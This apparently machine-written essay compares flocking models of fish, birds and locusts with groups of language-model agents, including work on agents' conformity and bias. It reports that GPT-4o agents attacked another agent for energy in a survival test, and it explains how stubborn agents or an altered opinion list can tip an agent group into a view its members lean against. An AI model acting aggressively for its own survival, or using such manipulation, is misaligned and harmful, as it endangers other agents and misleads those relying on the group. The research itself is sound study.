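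Milling and parallel schools swim at similar speeds and densities, and a fish's surroundings look nearly the same to it in both. Tunstrøm and colleagues conclude that the two states appear to be bistable. But it is hard to tell from recordings of spontaneous switching whether a school is bistable or drifting randomly near a border between the two states, the alternative that Chan and Kanso raised for the simulated school.

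Swarms are slower and denser than groups in either ordered state. In the 1995 Vicsek model, by contrast, crowding produces order. Tunstrøm and colleagues could not tell whether slowing down makes shiners disordered or disorder makes them slow down, and they suspect both.

The number of fish needed to form a mill varies widely. Calovi and colleagues' simulated flagtails needed about 60 at a setting where attraction was strong. In *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish*, groups of three live zebrafish, the geometric minimum for showing all these states, switched between swarming, milling and parallel travel.

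Animals may live close to a tipping point because doing so benefits them. In *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*, Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues simulated populations with rules based on measurements of shiners. Individuals repelled one another at close range, attracted one another most strongly at two to four body lengths, and slowed where food was good. Over many generations, the populations evolved towards settings at which small changes in individual speed altered the state of the whole group. These groups could track a moving patch of food that no member could track alone, and social populations obtained about five times as much food as asocial ones. If selection has worked like this on real shiners, it would help explain why they switch so readily.

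### A number of neighbours instead of a distance

When a group in the zonal model spreads out, each member has fewer others within range, and those at the edge may lose contact. Starlings under attack from a falcon spread out and bunch up violently, yet the flock soon re-forms.

Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007), in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, reconstructed the three-dimensional positions of birds in ten starling flocks over Rome, the largest with 2,600 birds. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly ahead or behind. This bias is weaker for the second nearest neighbour, weaker again for the third, and absent for distant birds, which are equally likely to be in any direction. They took the point where the bias disappears as the limit of interaction, and expressed it both as a number of birds, n, and as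 a distance in metres, r.

Within one flock, nobody can tell which of the two matters, because they are tied together by

r ≈ r₁ n^(1/3)

where r₁ is the average distance to the nearest neighbour. (The number of birds inside a sphere grows with the cube of its radius.) But r₁ ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. If starlings responded to everyone within a fixed distance, each would have about ten times as many influential neighbours in the densest flock as in the sparsest. In fact the number stayed at around six or seven and showed no significant correlation with spacing. By the formula, the range in metres then has to stretch from about 1.3 in the densest flock to 2.8 in the sparsest.

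Ballerini and colleagues also simulated a predator's attack on flocks that followed each rule. When birds responded to neighbours within a fixed distance, the flock most often broke into five pieces. When they responded to a fixed number of neighbours, it most often stayed whole.

The scoter study does not contradict this result. The scoters' spacing varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.25 body lengths, so selecting neighbours by a fixed distance or by a fixed number would give much the same set. Lukeman and colleagues also did not test a model that replaced the zones with a fixed number of neighbours.

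Jackdaws seem to use both rules. Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, filmed wild jackdaws in Cornwall flying to their roosts on winter evenings, and flocks they had gathered by playing jackdaw alarm calls near a model predator. On the way to the roost, each bird interacted with seven or eight neighbours, however far away they were. Near the model predator, each bird interacted with the neighbours within about five metres.

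Flocks on their way to the roost were almost perfectly parallel at every density. Around the predator, polarisation increased roughly as density to the power 0.37, so flocks seven times as dense were about twice as ordered. Order starts to appear at a density close to zero, so the curve rises steadily without a jump, although Ling and colleagues describe it as a dramatic transition. They acknowledge that birds with a common destination would fly in parallel anyway, which weakens their account of the roosting flocks. Simulation gives that account some support, because order no longer depended on density when they replaced the fixed distance in their model with the eight nearest neighbours.

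For jackdaws, then, density belongs on the phase map in one situation and is irrelevant in the other. Someone who had studied only roosting flocks would have no reason to expect that thinning out a flock could disorder it. (The comparable question for AI agents is whether they react to the number of their contacts doing something or to the fraction.)

### Order without matching headings

The phases in the 2002 map depend most on the alignment radius, but heading alignment is the part of the zonal rule with the weakest support from measurement. Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues filmed mosquitofish in groups of two, four and eight for *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish* (2011). The fish braked when a neighbour was less than about 6 cm ahead and sped up towards one farther away. They turned towards a neighbour's position, but there was only weak evidence that they matched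 its heading. The researchers suggest that the groups become parallel because fish follow those in front. A fish's direction agreed best with the direction the fish ahead had taken a second earlier.

The dispute over locusts is about the same rule. Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006), in *From disorder to order in marching locusts*, reported that young desert locusts switch rapidly from disordered to ordered movement at a critical density. According to *LOCUST MARCHING ORDERS*, they filmed between five and 120 locusts in a ring-shaped arena for eight hours at a time. Marching began at about 25 locusts per square metre, according to BioEd Online's *when locusts swarm en masse*. The result became a standard confirmation of the Vicsek model, in which random errors in heading cancel out better when each individual has more neighbours to average over.

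Couzin, who had worked on the 2006 experiment, returned to the question with another team. In a real swarm, density and order tend to rise together, so observers cannot tell which of them a locust is responding to. In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to separate the two. They let a single locust walk freely among projected images of others, and varied the density of the virtual band (from one to 64 locusts per square metre) independently of its order. This is the animal equivalent of a response measured in context, because the experimenters decide exactly what the neighbours do. Over 421 trials, the real locusts followed more ordered bands more closely, and density made no significant difference.

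Another of their experiments tested directly whether locusts match headings. They placed each of 50 locusts midway between two virtual bands marching side by side in the same direction. If locusts attract one another and match headings, the attractions to the two bands should cancel and the locust should march with them. Instead, most of the locusts turned roughly at right angles to the marching direction and headed for one of the bands.

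Sayin and colleagues also ruled out a simple visual reflex as the cause of marching. Locusts reared alone turned with a pattern of moving dots at least as readily as locusts reared in groups, but only those reared in groups marched with a virtual band. They propose instead that a locust's brain represents the directions of its neighbours as competing peaks of activity, and that the locust walks in the direction of the peak that wins. This model correctly predicted that a locust behind two virtual locusts walking side by side walks midway between them while they are close together and follows one of them once they are far enough apart. In simulations, groups of individuals with this mechanism become highly ordered without any alignment rule.

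Sayin and colleagues also reanalysed the 2006 data. After allowing for the statistical effects of comparing groups of different sizes, they found no transition as density increased. "Things we thought we saw weren't there," Couzin told Physics Magazine in *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*. The physicist Alexandre Solon replies in the same article that nobody would expect the Vicsek model to describe such situations accurately, but that it captures universal properties and can predict the transition to collective motion in many cases.

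That is a fair defence of the model as physics, but it does not help anyone forecast what locusts will do. Buhl and colleagues had said that understanding the transition was crucial to controlling the pest. If the new analysis is right, a control programme that waited for bands to reach 25 insects per square metre would be monitoring the wrong quantity, because even a few locusts moving in the same direction can draw others along.

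### Why a good fit can fail

A band of locusts that match their neighbours' headings looks much like a band of locusts that chase the ones in front, because both march in one direction. The two rules give different predictions in unusual situations, such as the gap between two bands, so a model fitted only to ordinary marching could contain the wrong rule and still fit the data without error. The scoter data have the same problem. We would expect the agreement between two birds' headings to fall as the distance between them grows, whether the birds match their neighbours' headings or follow their neighbours.

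Correlations between animals are also a poor guide to the rule. Herbert-Read and colleagues found that a mosquitofish's turns were as strongly correlated with those of its second and third nearest neighbours as with those of its nearest. When they fitted a model that separated the influence of each neighbour, the nearest dominated. A nearest neighbour 15 cm ahead produced about five times as much acceleration as a second nearest neighbour in the same position. The correlations with the more distant neighbours probably arise because influence passes from fish to fish. Herbert-Read and colleagues point out that earlier studies of birds relied on correlations or on the arrangement of neighbours, so the starlings' six or seven neighbours may include birds that affect a starling only through others. The contrast between dense and sparse flocks might well hold despite this objection, because a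 chain of influence a few birds long would also cover more distance in a sparser flock.

Grigoryan, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools*, analysed experiments in which one live fish swam with four robotic fish that could not react to it, and measured how long it spent in each position relative to them. They then simulated the experiment, replacing the live fish with an agent that followed classical rules of repulsion, alignment and attraction. These models matched the experiment closely, but only with very specific settings, and failed completely when the settings changed slightly. Real fish differ from one another and from day to day, so they are unlikely to use a rule that works only at one exact setting. When the researchers added a term for the fish's changing preference about where to swim, the model matched the experiment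 even with small errors in its settings.

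## What takes the place of distance between AI agents

In the zonal model, distance determines which neighbours an animal responds to and whether the response is repulsion, alignment or attraction. Most software agents have no position, so the flocking results can carry over only if something else determines both. The table lists five candidates. Its entries for attraction, alignment and repulsion are analogies, not established definitions.

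| What is varied | Attraction | Alignment | Repulsion | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | Seeking out contacts' contacts | Copying what most contacts do | Doing what contacts are not doing | Gap between the shares giving each answer |
| Group size shown in the prompt | Joining the larger camp | Giving the group's usual answer | Avoiding the popular option | Share of agents using one option |
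| Length of memory | Returning to partners who cooperated | Repeating a partner's last move | Leaving partners who did not cooperate | Cooperation rate |
| Largest difference of opinion an agent heeds | Moving towards a similar opinion | The same as attraction | Moving away from a very different opinion | Number of separate camps |
| Dependence on a common resource | Going where others found supply | Using it at the same times | Avoiding what is crowded | Peak use relative to capacity |

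### Contacts, group size and memory

The number of contacts replaces only half of what distance does, because it determines who influences an agent but not what kind of influence they have. Its effect also depends on whether the agent responds to the number or the proportion of contacts who have acted. If an agent shares a post once three contacts have shared it, going from ten contacts to thirty makes sharing more likely. If it waits until 30% of its contacts have shared the post, the same increase raises the number of sharers it needs from three to nine.

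Group size can change in two ways. An operator can change the numbers in a prompt from "7 of 10 agents" to "70 of 100", which leaves the fraction the same. Or the population can grow while every agent's prompt stays the same, much as a school of shiners can grow without its members' local rules changing. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that groups of 24 agents sometimes settle on the opposite of what their members preferred before interacting.

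Memory extends an agent's influence in time. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) varied memory in 100 agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The agents move about a square plane 500 units wide and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone within 50 units. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. At every step, an agent chooses whether to cooperate and where to move. Its prompt shows its neighbours' positions and current choices, plus its last few encounters with each of them. Most runs also gave each agent a random set of personality scores.

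| Past encounters shown | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours in range, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 3.75 | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.65 | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.48 | 51% |

Agents with personalities and no memory gathered in stable cooperative clusters. When they remembered one encounter, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and when they remembered three, the agents scattered and defected. Random placement would give each agent about 3.1 neighbours in range, and the agents with the longest memories had fewer. All three phases occurred at the same interaction radius.

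Most of the change came between no memory and one encounter. That step also adds a new kind of information to the prompt, so it is hard to tell whether the memory's length or its presence matters more. Hishiki and colleagues also scored the emotional tone of the sentences in which agents mentioned the past, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 with three encounters. The average for the first 30 steps also fell, from +0.49 to −0.09, which they take as evidence that the model interprets a longer record more negatively. The agents may also have had worse experiences to report by then.

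### Differences of opinion and shared resources

In bounded-confidence models, agents heed only those who think nearly as they do. The version that Hegselmann and Krause published in 2002 gives each agent an opinion x on a numerical scale. At every step, the agent adopts the average of all opinions, its own included, that lie within a distance ε of its own:

xᵢ(next) = average of all xⱼ with |xⱼ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

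A modest change in the interaction range ε can switch a group from two camps to consensus. Suppose five agents start with opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. If ε is 0.25, the agent at 0.4 ignores the one at 0.7, and after two steps the group has split into camps at 0.2 and 0.8. If ε is 0.35, those two agents influence each other and draw the rest together, and after five steps all five agents hold the opinion 0.43.

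Of the five candidates, ε comes closest to a distance, but its model only partly resembles a flock. An opinion on a single scale has a position but no heading, so moving towards another agent's opinion and matching it are the same. The model also has no equivalent of a mill. The order of the zones differs too, because fish repel one another at close range, whereas models that add repulsion between opinions usually apply it to agents whose opinions are far apart.

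An operator can set ε if the software filters messages by similarity, as when a feed shows each agent only like-minded posts. Otherwise ε is a property of the language model. To estimate it, a researcher could show an agent opinions farther and farther from its own and record how much its own opinion shifts.

Agents that share a resource can affect one another without exchanging messages. Their interaction range is the number of agents that use the same road, server or budget. The natural response is repulsion, since each agent does better by avoiding what others are using. But one agent's use reduces what is left for all the others at once, so none of them is nearer or farther than another.

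### Where the analogy breaks

Birds change neighbours as they fly, whereas most networks of agents are fixed, and this difference can decide whether order is possible. In the XY model, arrows at fixed points on a flat grid turn towards their neighbours' directions. If there is any noise, they cannot keep a common direction across an unlimited grid. *Equilibrium and non-equilibrium properties of active matter systems* (2026) attributes the ability of particles in the Vicsek model to do so to their collective movement. When agents choose between only two answers, however, they can become ordered even on a fixed grid. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* uses such a grid, where each agent answers yes or no and keeps the same four neighbours throughout.

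Messages also carry content. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) points out that animal groups rely on simple responses to simple stimuli, while language-model agents coordinate through natural language. Ten contacts who repeat one argument may have a different effect from ten who each offer their own, although the range is ten in both cases. More contact may not help if agents are bad at combining what they hear. *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single local rule for interchangeable agents without names or roles, whose contacts may change from round to round. In the test problems, each agent held a piece of the information and could pass messages only through a few links. With 64 agents, the trained rule solved 58.2 per cent of the problems. Agents with fixed rules, or whose exchanges left no lasting trace, solved about 15 per cent, and further interaction alone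 did not close the gap.

Simulated fish are usually identical, but agents may differ in model, role and aim. In the memory experiment, removing the personalities raised cooperation at one remembered encounter from 26 to 83 per cent. Different models can also respond in opposite ways to the same neighbour. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put pairs of agents with little energy in a world without any more of it. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent. (All the percentages in this test are multiples of a sixth, so there were probably only six trials per model.)

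Unlike the fish in the zonal model, agents can also reason about the group. Wang placed agents on a triangular grid and asked each to take one of three roles so that no agent shared a role with any of its six neighbours. An agent can get stuck in a role that clashes with one neighbour when both other roles would clash with more. The prompt offered a tool that draws a role at random, with weights chosen by the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 used it to leave the stuck position in 21 of 96 queries, while three other current models almost never did. When Wang asked for reasons in a separate set of queries, agents changed role in ten replies and each time explained that the clashing neighbour sees the same situation, so the clash remains if both stay put.

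On a grid of 81 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 removed every clash by round 22 in one run and round 34 in another. The other models still had between 17 and 22 clashes at round 40. The stated reason for making random moves did not strictly apply, because neighbours on this grid never moved at the same time. The random moves still helped because they let agents temporarily accept an extra clash and escape arrangements that no single improvement could fix.

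### Language models as boids

A few experiments do give language models positions, which makes the comparison with flocks more direct. Two are based on *boids*, the simulated birds Craig Reynolds introduced in 1987. Boids follow rules of separation, alignment and cohesion, which correspond to repulsion, heading alignment and attraction in the zonal model.

*LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) puts each of these rules into its own prompt. At every time step, each boid sent all three prompts to a cloud-hosted GPT model, and the program combined the replies into a new velocity. With three boids, five steps and 30 trials, this took 1,350 prompts. Ordinary boids were better at staying together and keeping their spacing, and the language-model boids varied more from trial to trial. Rahman and colleagues attribute the variation to loose wording such as "move slightly". The language-model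 version took about 300 times as long to run.

This design could not have revealed phases like those of the 2002 map. Groups in that zonal model could take thousands of steps to settle, but these boids ran for only five steps. The prompts also used the same radius for alignment and cohesion, although the phases of the zonal model depend largely on how far alignment reaches within the range of attraction.

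Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, kept the flocking rules the same and changed the wording. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and went through five versions of the prompt:

1. A general description of the rules produced replies that the simulation mostly could not read, and no flock.
2. An instruction to reply only in a fixed data format produced small, short-lived clusters. Some birds turned in the opposite direction to the one intended.
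3. A statement that headings follow the compass, with 0° as north, produced larger clusters, though some birds still wandered off.
4. A request for an explanation before the answer made the headings much more consistent.
5. An instruction to turn whichever way is shorter produced large, stable flocks.

Changing only the wording of the prompt took the agents from no flock to a stable one, so a phase map for such agents would have to hold the prompt fixed or treat it as another axis. The evidence for the intermediate steps is weak because Jimenez-Romero and colleagues describe what they saw at each step but don't give an order parameter.

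The next experiment placed five GPT-4o birds among 25 ordinary, rule-following ones for 800 steps and was run five times. The GPT-4o birds tended to stay at the edges of flocks and had fewer collisions. They had a median of 5.4 neighbours flying in nearly the same direction, compared with 9.4 for the ordinary birds around them and 11.2 in a flock of only ordinary birds. Because the 25 ordinary birds could hold the flock together, the experiment cannot show whether 30 GPT-4o birds would have formed a flock on their own.

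A sample reply printed in the paper also shows how an agent can depart from its stated rule unnoticed. The bird is heading 138°, and its one neighbour is at a bearing of about 172° and heading 248°. The reply correctly turns the bird 5° towards the neighbour's heading. For cohesion, it should turn the bird towards the neighbour's position, but it uses the neighbour's heading again. The final answer of 146° is still correct because both directions happen to lie clockwise and the cohesion turn is limited to 3°. If the neighbour had been on the other side, the same mistake would have turned the bird away from it.

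### Language models on grids

SwarmBench, which Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, is the closest thing to an experiment on range. Each agent sees the five-by-five square of grid cells around it and can send short anonymous messages to agents within view. Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models on five tasks: surrounding a prey, switching a light on and off in unison, carrying food to a nest, forming a shape, and pushing a heavy block out of an exit. They call the shape task "flocking", but it scores how closely the agents' positions match a target such as a hollow square, so a high score doesn't show that the agents are moving in the same direction.

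No model was best at every task. Gemini 2.0 Flash led in the shape task, while only two models scored in the block task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at switching lights in unison, averaging 12.6 successes over five runs, but with a standard deviation of 9.6. All 13 models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Ruan and colleagues also varied the width of the view (three, five or seven cells) and the number of agents (8, 12 or 16), using only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Widening the view from three cells to five improved results in four of the tasks. Widening it to seven added little and slightly worsened results in the block-pushing task. Adding agents helped with pushing the block, but agents got in one another's way when carrying food. For catching prey, 12 agents worked best.

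These results show that range matters for language-model agents, but they don't show that it produces phases. Three widths are too few to locate a tipping point, and a task score can rise without any change in the type of group behaviour. The view also sets how far messages travel, so widening it changes both what agents see and whom they hear. A wider view also makes the prompt longer, and Ruan and colleagues suspect that the extra material distracts the model from what is nearby. Increasing a simulated fish's alignment radius has no comparable effect.

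They also found that in several tasks, an agent's next action was easier to predict from the messages it received than from what it saw. But the group's score was only weakly related to measures of message content, and more strongly related to measures of movement. An agent can therefore respond strongly to its neighbours' messages without the group gaining much from them.

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami measured polarisation itself. Up to 60 agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells collected energy from two rich patches. Each agent saw two cells in every direction and exchanged messages up to three cells away. Nobody had told the agents to flock, but those run by GPT-4.1-mini had early episodes in which P rose above 0.8 within a patch. The episodes died away once energy was plentiful. Agents heading for the same food would move in parallel even if they ignored one another, and P can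 easily be high by chance when a patch holds few agents. Ruling out shared food as the explanation would require checking whether agreement in heading falls with distance, as Lukeman and colleagues did for scoters.

The clearest ordering so far comes from current models. Wang put 12 agents on a three-lane ring track, six travelling each way, and let each see two cells ahead and behind. In five of eight runs of 100 rounds, the agents sorted themselves until every lane was one-way. These were all four runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and one of the four with GPT-6.2 Astra, a run in which the agents had the random-draw tool. Without the tool, a blocked agent that met the same situation again changed its answer about half the time with Claude Opus 5.5 and about one time in twenty with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two agents that meet head-on stay stuck if they repeat their answers. The sorted runs differed in which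 lanes went which way, much as mills differ in their direction of rotation. Wang draws no conclusion about phase transitions because there was only one run for each combination of model, tool and starting arrangement.

### The map nobody has drawn

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the ranges of repulsion, alignment and attraction separately for language-model agents and mapped the resulting phases. Such maps exist for machines with fixed rules. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) maps phases by the strengths of attraction and alignment. In its outdoor test, ten drones switched repeatedly between swarming and flying in parallel as the experimenters alternated the alignment strength between 0.075 and 0.4.

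One obstacle is the time and money needed to run the simulations. Rahman and colleagues needed about 2.3 seconds to update one boid once. A single point on the 2002 map required 30 runs of 100 individuals for up to 5,000 steps, or as many as 15 million updates. At that speed, 15 million updates would take about 400 days if run one after another. Running many requests in parallel would take far less time, but each request would still cost money.

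It is also unclear which axes the map should have. Operators usually give language-model agents a goal and let the model decide how to respond to each neighbour. *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025) shows that changing the goal can change the collective behaviour of simpler agents, which learn by trial and error how to combine alignment with attraction. When the training penalised agents only for being far from their neighbours, they learned to rely on attraction and formed a swarm. When it also penalised them for being too close, they learned to align strongly at short and medium distances and travelled as a flock.

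## How conformity and bias lock groups of AI agents into an opinion

One phase map for language-model agents does exist, but instead of distance, its axes are how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees and how strongly the agent itself leans towards one answer. The map shows where a group can settle on and keep an opinion that its members lean against. It is based on two experiments led by Giordano De Marzo, a physicist at the University of Konstanz. In both experiments, every agent sees the opinions of all the others, so the interaction range is always the whole group.

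### Choosing between two letters

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), agents choose between two opinions, named only "k" and "z", with no reason to prefer either. Half the group starts with each. At every step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it every other agent's current opinion, and prompts it to choose which opinion to support. The prompt includes neither an instruction to agree nor the agent's own current opinion, and the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.

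When 50 agents each chose about ten times, groups run by GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, while groups run by GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured each model's response in context. They describe the group by m, the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, which runs from −1 to +1. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion followed the curve

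P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero. The majority force, β, sets how steep it is. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first opinion, so m = 0.2. An agent then chooses that opinion with probability 0.55 if β = 0.5, 0.60 if β = 1, and 0.69 if β = 2. A small majority therefore shrinks when the agents' β is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

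If we count a choice of the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1, the average choice is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group stops drifting when this matches its present state:

m = tanh(βm)

Below β = 1, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. Above β = 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, one favoring each opinion. The majority grows gradually from an even split as β rises above 1. The group settles at about 75 to 25 at β = 1.1, and at about 98 to 2 at β = 2.

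A second threshold in β determines whether the group becomes unanimous quickly. When β is large, about N e^(−2β) of the N agents dissent at any moment, and this number falls to one at β = (ln N)/2. Above that value, ordinary fluctuations soon make the group unanimous. Below it, unanimity requires a rare fluctuation, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

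In most of the ten models, β fell as the group grew while this threshold rose, which limited the size of a unanimous group. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These figures are outdated, since the models are all from 2024 or earlier and the limit rose steeply with their scores on a test of general knowledge.

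An inability to count does not explain weak conformity. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow the majority in groups as small as 20, but when the prompt asked only for the most common letter in a list of 501 letters, with the two letters nearly balanced, it was right 80 per cent of the time.

Physicists know these equations from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and responds to the average of all the others. The match is less remarkable than it has been made out to be, because ½[tanh(x) + 1] is also the logistic curve, which statisticians fit to many kinds of yes-or-no responses. It is still useful, because physicists have already solved the equations for magnets, and those solutions can be used to turn a measured β into a forecast for the group.

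### Adding a bias

Letters were a deliberate choice. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes". They had a slight preference between "k" and "z" too, which the program cancelled by swapping the two at random. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, stopped cancelling such preferences and measured them. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social, with six trivial ones such as pizza against pasta. The curve needs one more number, the bias h:

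P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h favours the first opinion. The agent behaves as if h were added to the majority it sees, so an agent with h = 0.3 is undecided when the others are 65 to 35 against its preferred opinion (m = −0.3).

The group now stops drifting when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions. The group can settle with about 99 per cent supporting the preferred opinion or with about 3 per cent supporting it. The third solution, at 40 per cent, is unstable and separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. A group that starts with 35 per cent in favour will usually fall to about 3 per cent, although each agent would choose the preferred opinion six times in ten if the others were evenly split.

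De Marzo and colleagues saw this in groups of 50 agents run by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the groups always settled on the first. When a large enough majority started on the second, some runs ended there, and from a 90 to 10 split virtually all did. The Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it at first. Groups run by Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, always returned to that model's preferred side on the gender pair as well. Whether a starting majority can hold a group to the side its model doesn't prefer therefore depends on both the model and the subject.

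### Where the boundary lies

The group can lock only if a stable state exists on the side opposed to the bias. As the bias grows, that state and the unstable one move towards each other, and at a critical bias h_c they merge and vanish. At h_c, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] touches the line m without crossing it there, so the two have the same value and slope at the point of contact.

The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), so equal slopes require

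β{1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]} = 1

Equal values mean that the tanh can be replaced by m, which leaves β(1 − m²) = 1, or m² = 1 − 1/β. If h is positive, the opposed state is the negative root, m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into m = tanh[β(m + h)] and solving for h gives

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881. Half of 0.881 is 0.441, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

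The last column of this table translates the critical bias into behaviour that an evaluator could observe.

| β | Critical bias h_c | Chance that an agent at h_c chooses its preferred opinion when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

Strong conformity can therefore lock a group into rejecting an opinion that its members almost always choose when their peers are evenly divided. A test with evenly divided peers would not reveal this possibility.

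Each combination of model and opinion pair is a point on the map of β and h. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the pairs fell in the bistable region, |h| < h_c, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. In each of three model families, the larger model tended to have the higher β, though the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5.

To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues drew 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten simulations of each, with about 95 per cent of the agents starting on the side opposed to the bias. Groups below the boundary mostly stayed there, and groups above it returned to their preferred opinion. This is a real success for the theory, because β and h come from the choices of single agents shown a list of others. (How far such tests can replace a trial of the whole group is in dispute.)

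The map depends on the prompt. Five introductions to the list of opinions all produced curves with the same S shape, but β and h shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. For example, a pair may lock when the prompt describes a survey but recover when the prompt describes a discussion.

### Adding and removing stubborn agents

Someone can also push a group to the wrong side. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, to a group of 50 regular ones and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the opinion it had leaned against, and it stayed there afterwards. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect.

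They also changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to none, then up to 30 on the other side, and back again. On the gender pair, the group's opinion flipped at different points on the way out and on the way back. With no stubborn agents present, the group could therefore be on either side, depending on which side the last stubborn agents had taken.

As in the zonal model, the past affects the group only through its present state, which for the agents is the list of current opinions that each of them reads. The loops differ in shape, though, because the school passed through milling only when its alignment radius was widening, while the agents have the same two states in both directions. The case for bistability is also stronger for the agents than for the school, because the agents' equation follows from their measured responses.

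The loop alone would not have shown that the group had two stable states. The experimenters allowed only 50 steps after each change in the number of stubborn agents before measuring. If a step is one agent's choice, as elsewhere in the paper, each regular agent chose once on average, and more than a third did not choose at all. Even a group with one stable state would lag behind changes made at that pace. The runs that began on the opposed side are better evidence because their settings stayed fixed.

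The theory also predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group, and the observed numbers followed the prediction closely on average. For a group without bias, the formula gives about 10 stubborn agents per 100 regular ones at β = 1.5, 19 at β = 2 and 41 at β = 4. Stronger conformity therefore makes a group harder to tip, as well as harder to bring back. De Marzo and colleagues write that fewer than 10 per cent can suffice for pairs deep in the bistable region, but their formula places this near the region's narrow end, where β is below about 1.5.

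Bias makes it easier to tip a group toward its preferred opinion than away from it. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, it takes about 28 stubborn agents per 100 regular ones to tip the group away, but only about 11 stubborn agents with the preferred opinion to bring it back. An operator who discovers that a group is locked into the other opinion would have to intervene, but would need fewer stubborn agents than the attacker used.

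The regular agents respond to the list in their prompt, so an attacker may not need any agents of their own. Anyone who can alter the list, or post far more often than others, can make an opinion look like the majority view.

### Whether large groups conform less

The two experiments gave different results on group size. With letters, β fell as groups grew, and the 2026 journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, keeps that finding. With opinion pairs, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias shrank. If β falls, a large population drifts apart and cannot lock into an opinion, whereas a larger population locks more easily if β holds steady and the bias shrinks. The later paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

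Swapping the letters may be one reason, because it can make a bias look like weak conformity. For example, suppose an agent has β = 3 and a bias of 0.3 towards the letter "k". If the program swaps the letters half the time, the bias cancels on average, but the agent responds to a small majority as if its β were about 1.5. This could explain the decline only if, as the list got longer, the older models' preference for a letter grew and the bias in the opinion pairs shrank.

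The age of the models is a more likely explanation. The three models in the later test of group size (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini) are all newer than those in the letter experiment, where the most capable models already kept a high β in large groups. The prompts also differed, as the earlier one called the others "friends" and the later one called them AI agents. Separating these causes would require running both prompts on the same models.

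In very small groups, conformity seems to grow with size. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, showed models an easy visual question, such as which of two lines matches a third, along with the wrong answers of up to ten supposed participants. Most models gave the wrong answer more often as the number of participants rose, although a few large ones levelled off at three or four. Conformity dropped markedly if a fifth of the participants answered correctly. Conformity may rise over the first few agents, then level off, and decline in long lists only for weaker models, but no single experiment has covered that whole range.

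### Memory, partial views and gradual opinions

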